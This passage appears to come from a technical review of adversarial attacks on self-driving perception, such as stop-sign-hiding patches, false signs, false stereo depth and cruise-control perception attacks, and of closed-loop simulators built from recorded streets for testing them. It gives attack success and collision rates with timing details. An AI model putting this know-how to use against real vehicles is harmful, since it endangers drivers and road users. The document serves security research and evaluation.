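- **A car can release its brakes.** Wang and colleagues treat detections inside the braking distance as irrelevant. But if the tracker loses the sign after braking has begun, some planners may speed up again. With R = 6 and 20 frames a second, 0.3 seconds of misses is enough to delete the track.

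The approximation also depends on having a separate tracker. *AD²* found that errors in intermittent frames were enough to make end-to-end systems drive much worse.

### Cars that remember a sign

Some commercial cars have a filter much stronger than a tracker. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models with stop signs and speed limit signs in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four still had the sign in memory. An attack on such a car has to hide the sign for the whole approach, because the car stores the sign after one brief detection.

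Only two of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car hid the sign, but both worked in all three trials. The researchers had designed the attacks on publicly available detectors, so differences between those detectors and the cars' own networks may explain many of the failures. They also drove at only 5 mph for safety, which gave the cars six times as long to detect the sign as they would have at 30 mph.

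To estimate the effect of memory from ordinary detection tests, they divide a distance d into n ranges. If the attack hides the sign in a share fᵢ of frames in range i, and a car at speed v needs t seconds to memorise a sign, the chance of hiding it throughout is roughly:

Πᵢ fᵢ^( d / (n · v · t) )

RP₂ on YOLO v2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames within 30 metres. At 30 mph, the formula gives a missed-stop rate of 15% if the car needs a full second to memorise the sign and 2% if it needs half a second. The average over several speeds and memory times is 6.6%.

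Like the road tests, the formula estimates whether the car will ever register the sign, not whether it will brake in time. At 30 mph, detecting the sign in the last 15 metres is too late for a normal stop, and leaving out those metres raises the estimated chance of a miss from 15% to 85%. Much of that increase reflects YOLO v2's poor range, since it also misses most unaltered signs beyond 15 metres.

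### False detections need less time

Memory of past detections makes it easier to create a false sign than to hide a real one, because a single false detection can last. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a road test in which one method made a vehicle stop for a false stop sign in every trial, while the older methods never did.

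False distances can have a similar effect. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) studied stereo cameras, which estimate distance by matching the pictures from two lenses. Repeating patterns can cause wrong matches. With one commercial camera, an obstacle appeared up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a real driving setting, half a second of false depth triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. The effect also occurred in CARLA tests at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

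At 30 frames a second, half a second is 15 frames. Jia and colleagues' tracker starts a track after six detections and deletes one after 60 misses, so 15 frames are enough to start a track but not to delete one. An attacker can therefore more easily make a driving system that reacts quickly to obstacles stop by mistake than keep it from stopping. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), regular patterns such as fence stripes can cause the same error without an attacker, and sudden braking endangers the vehicles behind.

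A tracker can also make a false detection worse. Jia and colleagues showed that a few slightly misplaced detections can give an object's track a false velocity, which carries the track away from the object. Two or three frames were enough on average, because the tracker keeps following its own prediction after the detections are correct again.

Altered frames also disturbed steering more than missing ones on a small robot vehicle. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran a road-following network on the vehicle at 1–2 metres a second. When they cut the frame rate by 75% by dropping frames, the average steering deviation was 0.08 on the vehicle's own scale, compared with 0.02 in normal driving. Adversarial changes to the images raised it to between 0.27 and 0.42. But at the reduced frame rate, the robot moved at most 26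 centimetres between frames, whereas a car at 30 mph would move 1.8 metres. The experiment covered only steering, and Nguyen and colleagues note that their measures do not directly show lane departures or collisions.

### Following another car

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, also controls the accelerator and brakes. But its control loop is harder to rebuild from a recording, because the distance depends on the speeds of both vehicles. If a false reading makes the car speed up, the gap shrinks, while the recorded frames still show the gap that the original driver kept. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that attacks optimised offline do not suit such changing scenes.

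They therefore computed the changes to the camera images during each drive, while OpenPilot drove in the CARLA simulator. The same kind of change caused a collision in 3.5% of runs when it began at a random time and in every run when it began at a critical moment.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, used a shortcut similar to the stop-sign study's. They added errors of 10 to 38 metres, taken from earlier research, directly to the distance OpenPilot estimated, instead of altering pictures. A tracker doesn't filter out such errors, because they persist from frame to frame. Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident, although OpenPilot also crashed in half of the unattacked runs in which the vehicle ahead braked to a stop.

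The safeguards helped most when they had their own sensor. In Chen and colleagues' tests, emergency braking with an independent sensor prevented every accident caused by false distances. It prevented 19% when it used the same false distances as the cruise control, and a simulated driver who took 2.5 seconds to react prevented 40%. In the tests by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, emergency braking with an independent camera still left a collision rate of 48.7%, because the car's state changed so gradually that the brakes came on too late. Real emergency braking may be even less reliable, since it never activated in the road patch trials with a Camry.

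## Rebuilding recorded streets as navigable 3D scenes

Unlike a stop-sign test, a steering-attack test needs viewpoints that the recording lacks. The flat-road warp distorts anything above the road surface in these views. Some newer methods estimate the distance to each visible surface, either one frame at a time or for a whole street. Others train a network to predict the next frame directly.

### Redrawing a frame with estimated depth

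Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *VISTA 2.0*, presented a simulator that redraws recorded sensor data from the position of a simulated car. For the camera, it repeats four steps:

1. A kinematic model updates the car's position and heading from the steering.
2. The program looks up the recorded frame whose camera position was closest to the car's new position.
3. It uses the depth of each pixel (the distance to the point it shows) to turn the frame into coloured points in 3D.
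4. It projects these points into the simulated car's camera.

The steering moves the camera, so this is a closed-loop test. A pixel in column u and row w that shows a point at depth Z moves to column u′ and row w′:

λ · (u′, w′, 1)ᵀ = K · ( Z · R · K⁻¹ · (u, w, 1)ᵀ + t )

K is a 3×3 matrix with the focal lengths and the image centre, R and t are the rotation and shift between the two camera positions, and λ is again a scale factor.

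In the earlier example of a raised point 10 metres ahead, the flat-road warp shifted the point by 22.5 pixels instead of the correct 45. VISTA would shift it by 41 pixels if its depth estimate were 10% too large. On a flat road, the warp places the lane lines exactly, while VISTA with the same depth error would misplace them by 4 pixels at that distance.

The second step chooses a frame by where it was recorded rather than when. If the simulated car drives more slowly than the recorded one, a vehicle ahead appears where it was when the recorded car passed that spot, although it should have moved on by the time the simulated car gets there. The method therefore suits lane keeping on quiet roads better than driving in traffic.

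VISTA also redraws lidar data, the clouds of points that a laser scanner measures, as if the scanner had been in a different position. A scanner's beams fan out in rings from its position, so simply moving the recorded points would leave them in the wrong pattern and include some that the scanner couldn't see from its new position. VISTA removes points that lie farther away than the average of their neighbours in the same direction. A neural network fills in the gaps, and VISTA samples the result along the beams that the moved scanner would send out. For event cameras, which report only changes in brightness, VISTA interpolates between video frames and creates an event wherever the brightness has changed by more than a threshold.

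Amini and colleagues compared the simulator with a real car. They recorded about three hours of driving and trained two steering networks for each sensor, one on the human drives and one on redrawn views that included off-centre positions. In daytime scenes, the camera network trained on human drives had the smaller open-loop error but crashed in 8% of closed-loop simulations, compared with 0.2% for the one trained on redrawn views. On a test track, when the car started displaced by 2 metres and rotated by 30°, the network trained on human drives recovered 27% of the time and the one trained on redrawn views recovered 90% of the time.

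The simulator therefore correctly predicted which camera network was better. It was less reliable for event cameras. The network trained on redrawn data stayed closer to the lane centre than the other network in five of six simulated conditions. On the track, it strayed further from the centre than the other network, although the safety driver had to intervene less often.

### Problems with redrawing single frames

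Comma formerly trained OpenPilot's models in a reprojective simulator that redraws frames in a similar way. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator's problems. Depth maps are noisy, and other drivers in the recording do not react to what the simulated car does. The redrawn picture also has gaps wherever a nearer object hid something. If the corner of a parked van is 10 metres away and the wall behind it is 30 metres away, moving the camera half a metre sideways shifts the van by 45 pixels and the wall by 15. This can uncover a 30-pixel-wide strip of wall that is missing from the recorded frame, so the program has to generate it.

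Reflections are another problem, especially at night. Suppose a street lamp 6 metres high stands 40 metres ahead on a wet road. Its reflection appears on the road surface 6.7 metres from a camera mounted 1.2 metres above the ground. If the camera moves half a metre sideways, the lamp and its real reflection both shift by 11 pixels. A program that treats the reflection as paint on the road shifts it by 67 pixels. This error could matter a great deal for a lane detector, because a bright streak can resemble a lane line.

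All these errors grow with distance from the recorded position, and Goff and colleagues usually kept that distance below 4 metres. A lane departure of 0.735 metres is well within that range.

The most troublesome errors for an attack study are those that reveal where the car is. Comma trained its driving model to return towards a good path, and the model learned to use distortions in the image to tell how far the car had moved from the recorded position. To prevent this, Goff and colleagues added noise that limited the output of the image-processing network to about 700 bits. The resulting model returned to a good lane position in all 24 tests in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator without these distortions, while a model trained only on recorded human driving did so in 5.

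The same clue could bias an attack test. A driving model trained on redrawn frames might use distortions that no real camera produces to recover from a patch, and the test would then understate the danger. The distortions might also make a model without such training drive worse than it would on the road. Goff and colleagues did not test attacks, so the size of either effect is unknown.

### Fitting a scene with Gaussian splatting

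Gaussian splatting combines many frames into a single 3D scene. A program first finds the same details in different frames and uses them to calculate the camera positions and a sparse set of 3D points. It then places a coloured, partly transparent blob at each point. It renders the blobs from a recorded camera position, compares the result with the recorded frame and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference, repeating these three steps thousands of times.

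Huang, Azfar and colleagues (2026), in *Real2Sim*, give the standard equations. A blob with centre μ fades with distance from the centre:

g(x) = exp( −½ · (x − μ)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (x − μ) )

The 3×3 matrix Σ sets the blob's size, stretch and orientation. To colour a pixel, the renderer goes through the blobs along the line of sight from front to back:

C = Σᵢ cᵢ · αᵢ · (1 − α₁) · … · (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

In this equation Σᵢ is a sum over the blobs, cᵢ is the colour of blob i, and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. If a dark blob with brightness 40 and opacity 0.7 lies in front of a bright one with brightness 200 and opacity 0.9, the pixel's brightness is 0.7 · 40 + 0.3 · 0.9 · 200 = 82, plus a little from whatever lies behind them. Every step is differentiable, so a program can compute how a change to a blob's colour would affect a detector's output.

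A moving car would spoil this fit, because it occupies a different place in each frame. Huang and colleagues follow an earlier method called Street Gaussians, which keeps the static background and each vehicle in separate sets of blobs. A detector finds and tracks the vehicles. The blobs of each vehicle stay fixed relative to that vehicle, and a rotation Rₜ and a shift Tₜ place them in the street at time t:

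x_street = Rₜ · x_vehicle + Tₜ

The renderer merges all the sets before drawing a frame. A researcher can move, turn or copy a vehicle by changing its rotation and position, which is impossible with a single redrawn frame.

An ordinary drive provides poor viewpoints for such a fit because the camera moves almost straight ahead. A point directly in front of the camera, at its own height, stays on the same pixel as the car approaches, so the frames contain little information about its distance. The fit can reproduce every recorded frame and still place that point at the wrong depth, and the error shows only when the simulated car moves sideways. The road surface is less affected because points on it move down the image as the car approaches. With the camera 1.2 metres above the ground, a lane marking appears 27 pixels below the horizon at 40 metres and 36 pixels below it at 30 metres.

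*HUGSIM* (2024) presents a closed-loop simulator built from more than 70 recorded sequences and identifies viewpoints outside the recorded range as one of the main challenges. According to *Argus* (2026), the widely used simulator AlpaSim keeps the car within 4 metres of the recorded path because its scenes are faithful only near that path.

### Closed-loop driving in a Munich street

Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, turned a recording into a scenario for the CARLA simulator and measured how closely a driving network behaved as it had in a real car. Their tool needs a sequence of front-camera images and the camera's position for each. It works as follows:

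1. A detector locates parked vehicles, from the images or from lidar if the recording includes it, and the user can correct the result by hand.
2. The program downloads the road layout from OpenStreetMap and builds a CARLA version of the street with the parked vehicles in place.
3. It masks the sky and the car's bonnet in the recorded images and fits splatted scenes to overlapping stretches of the street.
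4. It lines up the splatted scenes with the recorded camera positions.

During a drive, the network outputs a steering angle, CARLA moves the car, and the splatting renderer draws the next picture from the new camera position. The network's output moves the camera, as in VISTA, but CARLA's physics determines the car's motion.

Jannussi and colleagues tested DAVE-2, an end-to-end steering network from 2016, on a 450-metre residential street with three bends. A separate controller held the car at 20 km/h. They ran the network three times in the real car, three times on images rendered by splatting, and three times on CARLA's own images of the same street. They also compared the images at 3,144 viewpoints from the recorded drive.

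| Measure | CARLA's own pictures | Splatted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity to the recording (PSNR, higher is better) | 11.23 dB | 16.72 dB |
| Perceptual difference for each image (LPIPS) | 0.757 | 0.488 |
| Difference between whole sets of images (FID) | 245.9 | 37.7 |
| Difference between whole sets of images (KID) | 0.246 | 0.012 |
| Completed drives | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Distance from the real path (Fréchet distance) | – | 2.22 m |
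| Share of the path outside the driving corridor | – | 67.3% |
| Average steering jitter (1.167 in the real car) | – | 0.867 rad/s |

The real car completed all three drives. On CARLA's own rendered images, the network left the road twice and crashed once, each time after 20–23% of the route. Searching for adversarial inputs on those images would have been useless, because the network already failed without any adversarial input.

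The splatted pictures were much better but still far from exact. A PSNR of 16.72 dB corresponds to a typical error of 37 brightness levels per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with 70 for CARLA's pictures. UniAda shifted a network's steering on real video with pixel changes of at most 5 levels. Rendering errors do far less harm than deliberate changes of the same size, since nobody has chosen them to mislead the network. But a scene with errors this large is poorly suited to testing faint patterns and better suited to testing large, clearly visible patches.

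The simulated path also differed from the real one by more than an attack typically needs to shift a car. The Fréchet distance between the paths, roughly the largest gap when both are followed from start to finish, was 2.22 metres. That is three times the deviation that takes a car out of a highway lane. For two thirds of its path, the simulated car was outside the corridor that the researchers had defined, by 0.49 metres on average. A study of a patch could cancel part of this error by comparing drives with and without the patch in the same scene, but it would still test the patch from positions that the real car did not reach.

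Some of the difference may be ordinary variation. Jannussi and colleagues used the real drives as the reference, so their distance is zero by definition, and did not report how far one real drive was from another. The estimate is also rough because it comes from three drives on one street. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, reports that many simulators give different results when a run is repeated, which makes any such gap harder to measure.

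The low speed of 20 km/h further limits the result, because the lateral deviation from a given steering error over a given time grows with the square of the speed. At 29 metres a second (about 104 km/h), the deviation would be about 27 times as large. The scene also contains no moving traffic.

*Sim2Val* (2025) compares simulation with road tests across a wider range of events, including junctions, bends and stops. For each event, it replays the first 2 seconds of the recorded drive and simulates the next 8 in closed loop. Measures such as the average distance from the lane centre correlated highly with the road results.

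A high correlation between simulated and real results is useful even if the simulated values are wrong, because it lets researchers combine a few real drives with many simulated ones. If the correlation is ρ and simulated drives are plentiful, the variance of the estimated average falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. With a ρ of 0.75, 100 road drives would be as informative as about 230 without simulation. But these correlations come from ordinary driving, and an attacked car soon reaches positions where there are no real drives to compare it with.

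### Failures that come from the simulator

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, ran a recent version of OpenPilot through 433 reconstructed street scenes in AlpaSim, with no attack. It scored zero in 247 scenes (57%), and in 132 of these it had left the road or its route. Much of this is because OpenPilot can keep its lane and follow other cars but cannot make the turns at junctions that the task requires. After Gao and colleagues retrained part of the model on its own simulated drives, the number of zero scores fell to about 35.

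A few failures came from the simulator's controller, which follows a planned path without a penalty for steering hard. When the plan required more braking than the brakes could provide, the controller steered instead and spun the car. This happened in 32 of the 433 scenes when the researchers passed the retrained model's plan directly to the controller, so they added software that adjusts the plan's timing first. In an attack study, a patch that made the model brake suddenly could appear to have driven the car off the road when the controller was the cause. Running every scene without the patch would not reveal this error, because the model would brake suddenly only with the patch. The researcher would have to look at how the car left its lane.

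### Measuring a patch from many viewpoints

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) places adversarial patches in splatted scenes to find out where they work. It takes a patch that an existing method has optimised for one picture, adds it to the scene, and renders it from other distances and angles. It varies the viewpoint directly, without a driving system moving the camera. The set of conditions under which the patch still works is its operational envelope.

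A single altered picture of a splatted scene does not determine what an added patch looks like from other viewpoints. The program could match that picture with blobs that float in front of the surface or bleed into the background. Yuan and Zhang therefore keep the new blobs close to a plane fitted to the object's surface and penalise changes to the rest of the scene, including in other views.

They checked the results against photographs of printed patches on seven objects, three of them traffic signs. For each photograph, they rendered the scene from the same camera position and gave both pictures to an image classifier. They also tested a simpler method, which stretches a flat picture of the patch to fit the view and pastes it on.

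| Distance | Viewing angle | Success in photographs | Pasted patch | Patch in the 3D scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
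| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |

The patches succeeded in 45.3% of cases across all photographs and 46.0% in the 3D scenes. Yuan and Zhang describe this as 99.3% consistency, but that figure overstates the agreement because errors in opposite directions cancel. Weighting each row of the table equally gives an average agreement of 94% for the 3D scenes and 81% for pasted patches. The 3D scenes are still clearly better, especially for close side views, where the pasted patch seemed to work 60% of the time and the real one almost never did.

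The largest errors are at the distances that matter for driving. Beyond 3 metres, success rates measured in the scenes were 15 to 17 percentage points too high, and a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop even when braking hard. Yuan and Zhang suspect that the error grows with distance because the object covers fewer pixels, so a large sign or a longer lens might extend the reliable range. They treat the photographs as a calibration and rely mainly on near and medium distances.

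They then tested two object detectors on 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo dataset. To avoid attributing misses caused by difficult views to the patch, they subtracted the share of unaltered signs that the detector also missed. The scores of the original stop-sign attacks did not include this correction. The envelopes were lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side, and they differed between the two detectors.

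Yuan and Zhang also used object scenes from another dataset to test which parts of EoT help. Patches optimised without EoT hardly worked outside the original view. Random changes in perspective, rotation and scale produced most of the improvement, while random blur and camera noise alone produced almost none. Patches made for one scene were nearly useless in another scene with the same kind of object, so a result from a single recorded street may not apply to the next one.

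Most of these tests change one aspect of the view at a time. A steered car changes its position and heading together, so it may reach combinations that the tests did not include. But for a car that stays in its lane, the measured success rates could replace the detection rates at each distance that the stop-sign study took from phone videos. A researcher would then have to add a tracker and a braking model.

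### Optimising an altered surface through the renderer

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a splatted scene during its search for a surface pattern that makes object detectors miss a vehicle. The program renders the vehicle, runs a detector and follows the gradient back through the renderer to the colours of the blobs. It chooses the camera angle, distance and lighting for each picture, so no driving system moves the camera here either.

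An earlier version of the method produced false solutions. In ordinary splatting, a blob's colour depends on the viewing direction, which helps to reproduce highlights and reflections. As a result, the optimiser gave the same spot on the vehicle different patterns from different directions. Paint cannot do that, so the rendered images overstated what a real surface could achieve.

The new version gives each blob a fixed surface colour and values for roughness and metallic shine, and calculates the lighting separately. Lou and colleagues tested the final patterns on vehicles in CARLA. The detectors' average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that falls as they miss more vehicles) was 0.068 with the full method and 0.126 without this change, so the change made the patterns more effective.

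*ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used direction-dependent colour to make a car in splatted scenes look normal from the ground but like road surface from above, and several detectors missed it. The effect exists only in the scene file, so a research group that downloads a reconstructed street could end up measuring failures that somebody planted there. The study leaves open whether a physical object could reproduce any of the effect.

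Lou and colleagues also changed how the search chooses its viewpoints. With EoT, a pattern can do well on average and still fail from certain angles. R-PGA keeps a difficulty score sᵢ for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and updates it whenever that combination comes up with loss L:

sᵢ ← ½ · sᵢ + ½ · L

It then draws combination i with a probability proportional to exp(sᵢ), so a combination with a score of 1.0 is drawn about twice as often as one with a score of 0.3. Lou and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to minimising a smooth upper bound on the worst loss. Strictly, the equivalence holds only if the scores equal the current losses, but they lag behind because each update keeps half of the old score.

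Separating colour from lighting did not work for whole streets. The edges of a scene appear in few recorded pictures, and errors there in shape, material and lighting reinforced one another until the reconstruction collapsed. Lou and colleagues therefore rebuilt only the vehicle in 3D. A second network, trained on pictures from CARLA, repaints the original photograph behind it to match the lighting. This background shows the street from only one camera position, so a simulated car could not drive through it.

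In the CARLA tests, the pattern reduced the precision of the detector used in the search from 0.525 to 0.023. On a 1:24 model car with a printed pattern, precision fell from 0.913 to 0.284. The effect was weaker in strong and dim light than in normal light. The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the model, equivalent to 4.8 to 12 metres at full size, and viewed it from 30° or 60° above the horizontal. At full size, the camera would have been at least 2.4 metres higher than the vehicle, so the physical test does not include the view from a following car.

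Closed-loop attack studies on recorded streets have not yet altered the surfaces in the scene. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two end-to-end models on more than 500 recorded segments and found that they drove markedly worse among adversarial traffic, such as cars that cut in or brake suddenly. *AD²* reports that there is very little research on the closed-loop robustness of end-to-end driving.

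### Predicting the next frame

A world model needs no explicit 3D scene. Comma has worked on the idea for a decade. Santana and Hotz (2016), in *Learning a Driving Simulator*, trained a network to predict road video from the car's actions, but left driving inside the predicted video for later. The model that Goff and colleagues describe closes the loop:

1. The driving model receives the last 2 seconds of video and chooses how sharply to turn.
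2. A motion model calculates the car's next position and heading, including effects such as wind and delayed steering.
3. The world model starts from random noise and turns it into the next frame in 15 steps, guided by the earlier frames and the car's new position.
4. The predicted frame joins the video, and the cycle repeats five times a second.

A world model generates each frame using its earlier predictions, so errors in the images can accumulate. The road patch method avoids this by starting from a new recorded frame each time. Goff and colleagues reduced the accumulation by adding noise to the earlier frames during training, which made the world model less sensitive to errors in its own predictions.

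Comma's world model also receives one second of video recorded later in the same drive. This helps it show the car returning to a sensible path, and comma uses it to teach recovery. It is a drawback for an attack test because the model receives information about a future in which the car stayed in its lane.

The predicted video shows only part of the car's sideways movement. Goff and colleagues found this by having the car drift half a metre to each side in 1,500 simulated drives and using another network to measure the drift in the pictures. Suppose, for illustration, that the pictures show only 80% of the true deviation. A controller that steers back by 2° per metre would then balance a constant 1° attack at 0.63 metres from the lane centre instead of 0.5, because the centre appears closer than it is.

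The prediction may not preserve small patterns. Before the model processes a frame of 128 by 256 pixels, another network compresses its 98,304 colour values into 2,048 numbers. A patch that relies on fine detail could lose that detail or gain something new. The model's training data may also include few cars leaving their lanes. *ReSim* (2025) calls it infeasible to collect varied hazardous driving on real roads, so it adds data from other sources, including simulators.

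In ordinary driving, predicted video can be good enough to rank driving models. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compared four types of driving model on 501 scenes in AlpaSim, first with splatted scenes and then with a world model, and the ranking by total incidents was the same. The comparison uses the splatted scenes as a stand-in for reality because the cars stayed close to their recorded paths, but a successful steering attack would move a car away from its recorded path.

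Comma also tested both kinds of training on real roads. Over about two months, 500 users kept the system switched on for 48% of the distance they drove when it ran the model trained on redrawn frames, and 52% when it ran the model trained in predicted video. Both models are therefore usable, but these figures measure how much drivers relied on the system, not how accurate either simulator is.

### What the methods cost

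The methods differ in how many recordings they need and in whether the preparation has to start again for each street.

| Method | Recordings | Preparation | Does the steering move the camera? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA 2.0 | An ordinary drive | Depth for each frame | Yes |
| Cam2Sim | Images and camera positions from one street | A splatted scene and a CARLA map for each street | Yes |
| AdvScene | Pictures of one scene from many angles | A splatted scene for each place, with the patch added | No |
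| R-PGA | Pictures of one object from many angles | A splatted object with separate colour and lighting | No |
| Comma's world model | 400,000 minutes of driving | One long training run for all streets | Yes |

Fitting a splatted street has been slow. Huang and colleagues used 50,000 rounds of adjustment per scene on one high-end graphics card, and *Instant NuRec* (2026), from NVIDIA, says fitting usually takes hours of computation per clip. NVIDIA instead trained a network on about 40,000 driving clips to output the blobs directly. It needs one to five calibrated cameras and rebuilds a clip of 10 to 20 seconds in about 1.5 seconds. At that rate, the 100 road scenes in Sato and Chen's study would take about two and a half minutes. The result is slightly worse than a slow fit, but a researcher can use it as a starting point and refine it for a particular street.

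Huang and colleagues report that a finished scene renders at about 28 frames a second, faster than the 20 that OpenPilot's camera delivers. A thousand-round search over two seconds of driving needs 40,000 frames, which would take about 23 minutes to render at that speed, plus the time to run the driving software and compute the gradients. R-PGA's search used 20,000 rounds of eight pictures each on four graphics cards.

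At these speeds, a search could run in closed loop through a splatted street, with the driving software steering in every round. The optimiser would then have thousands of chances to find a pattern that works only because of a flaw in the renderer. Rendering the finished patch in a second, independently built scene would expose some of these false results. Photographs from matching positions, like those Yuan and Zhang took, would expose more if they cover the distances and angles from which a car's camera would view the patch.
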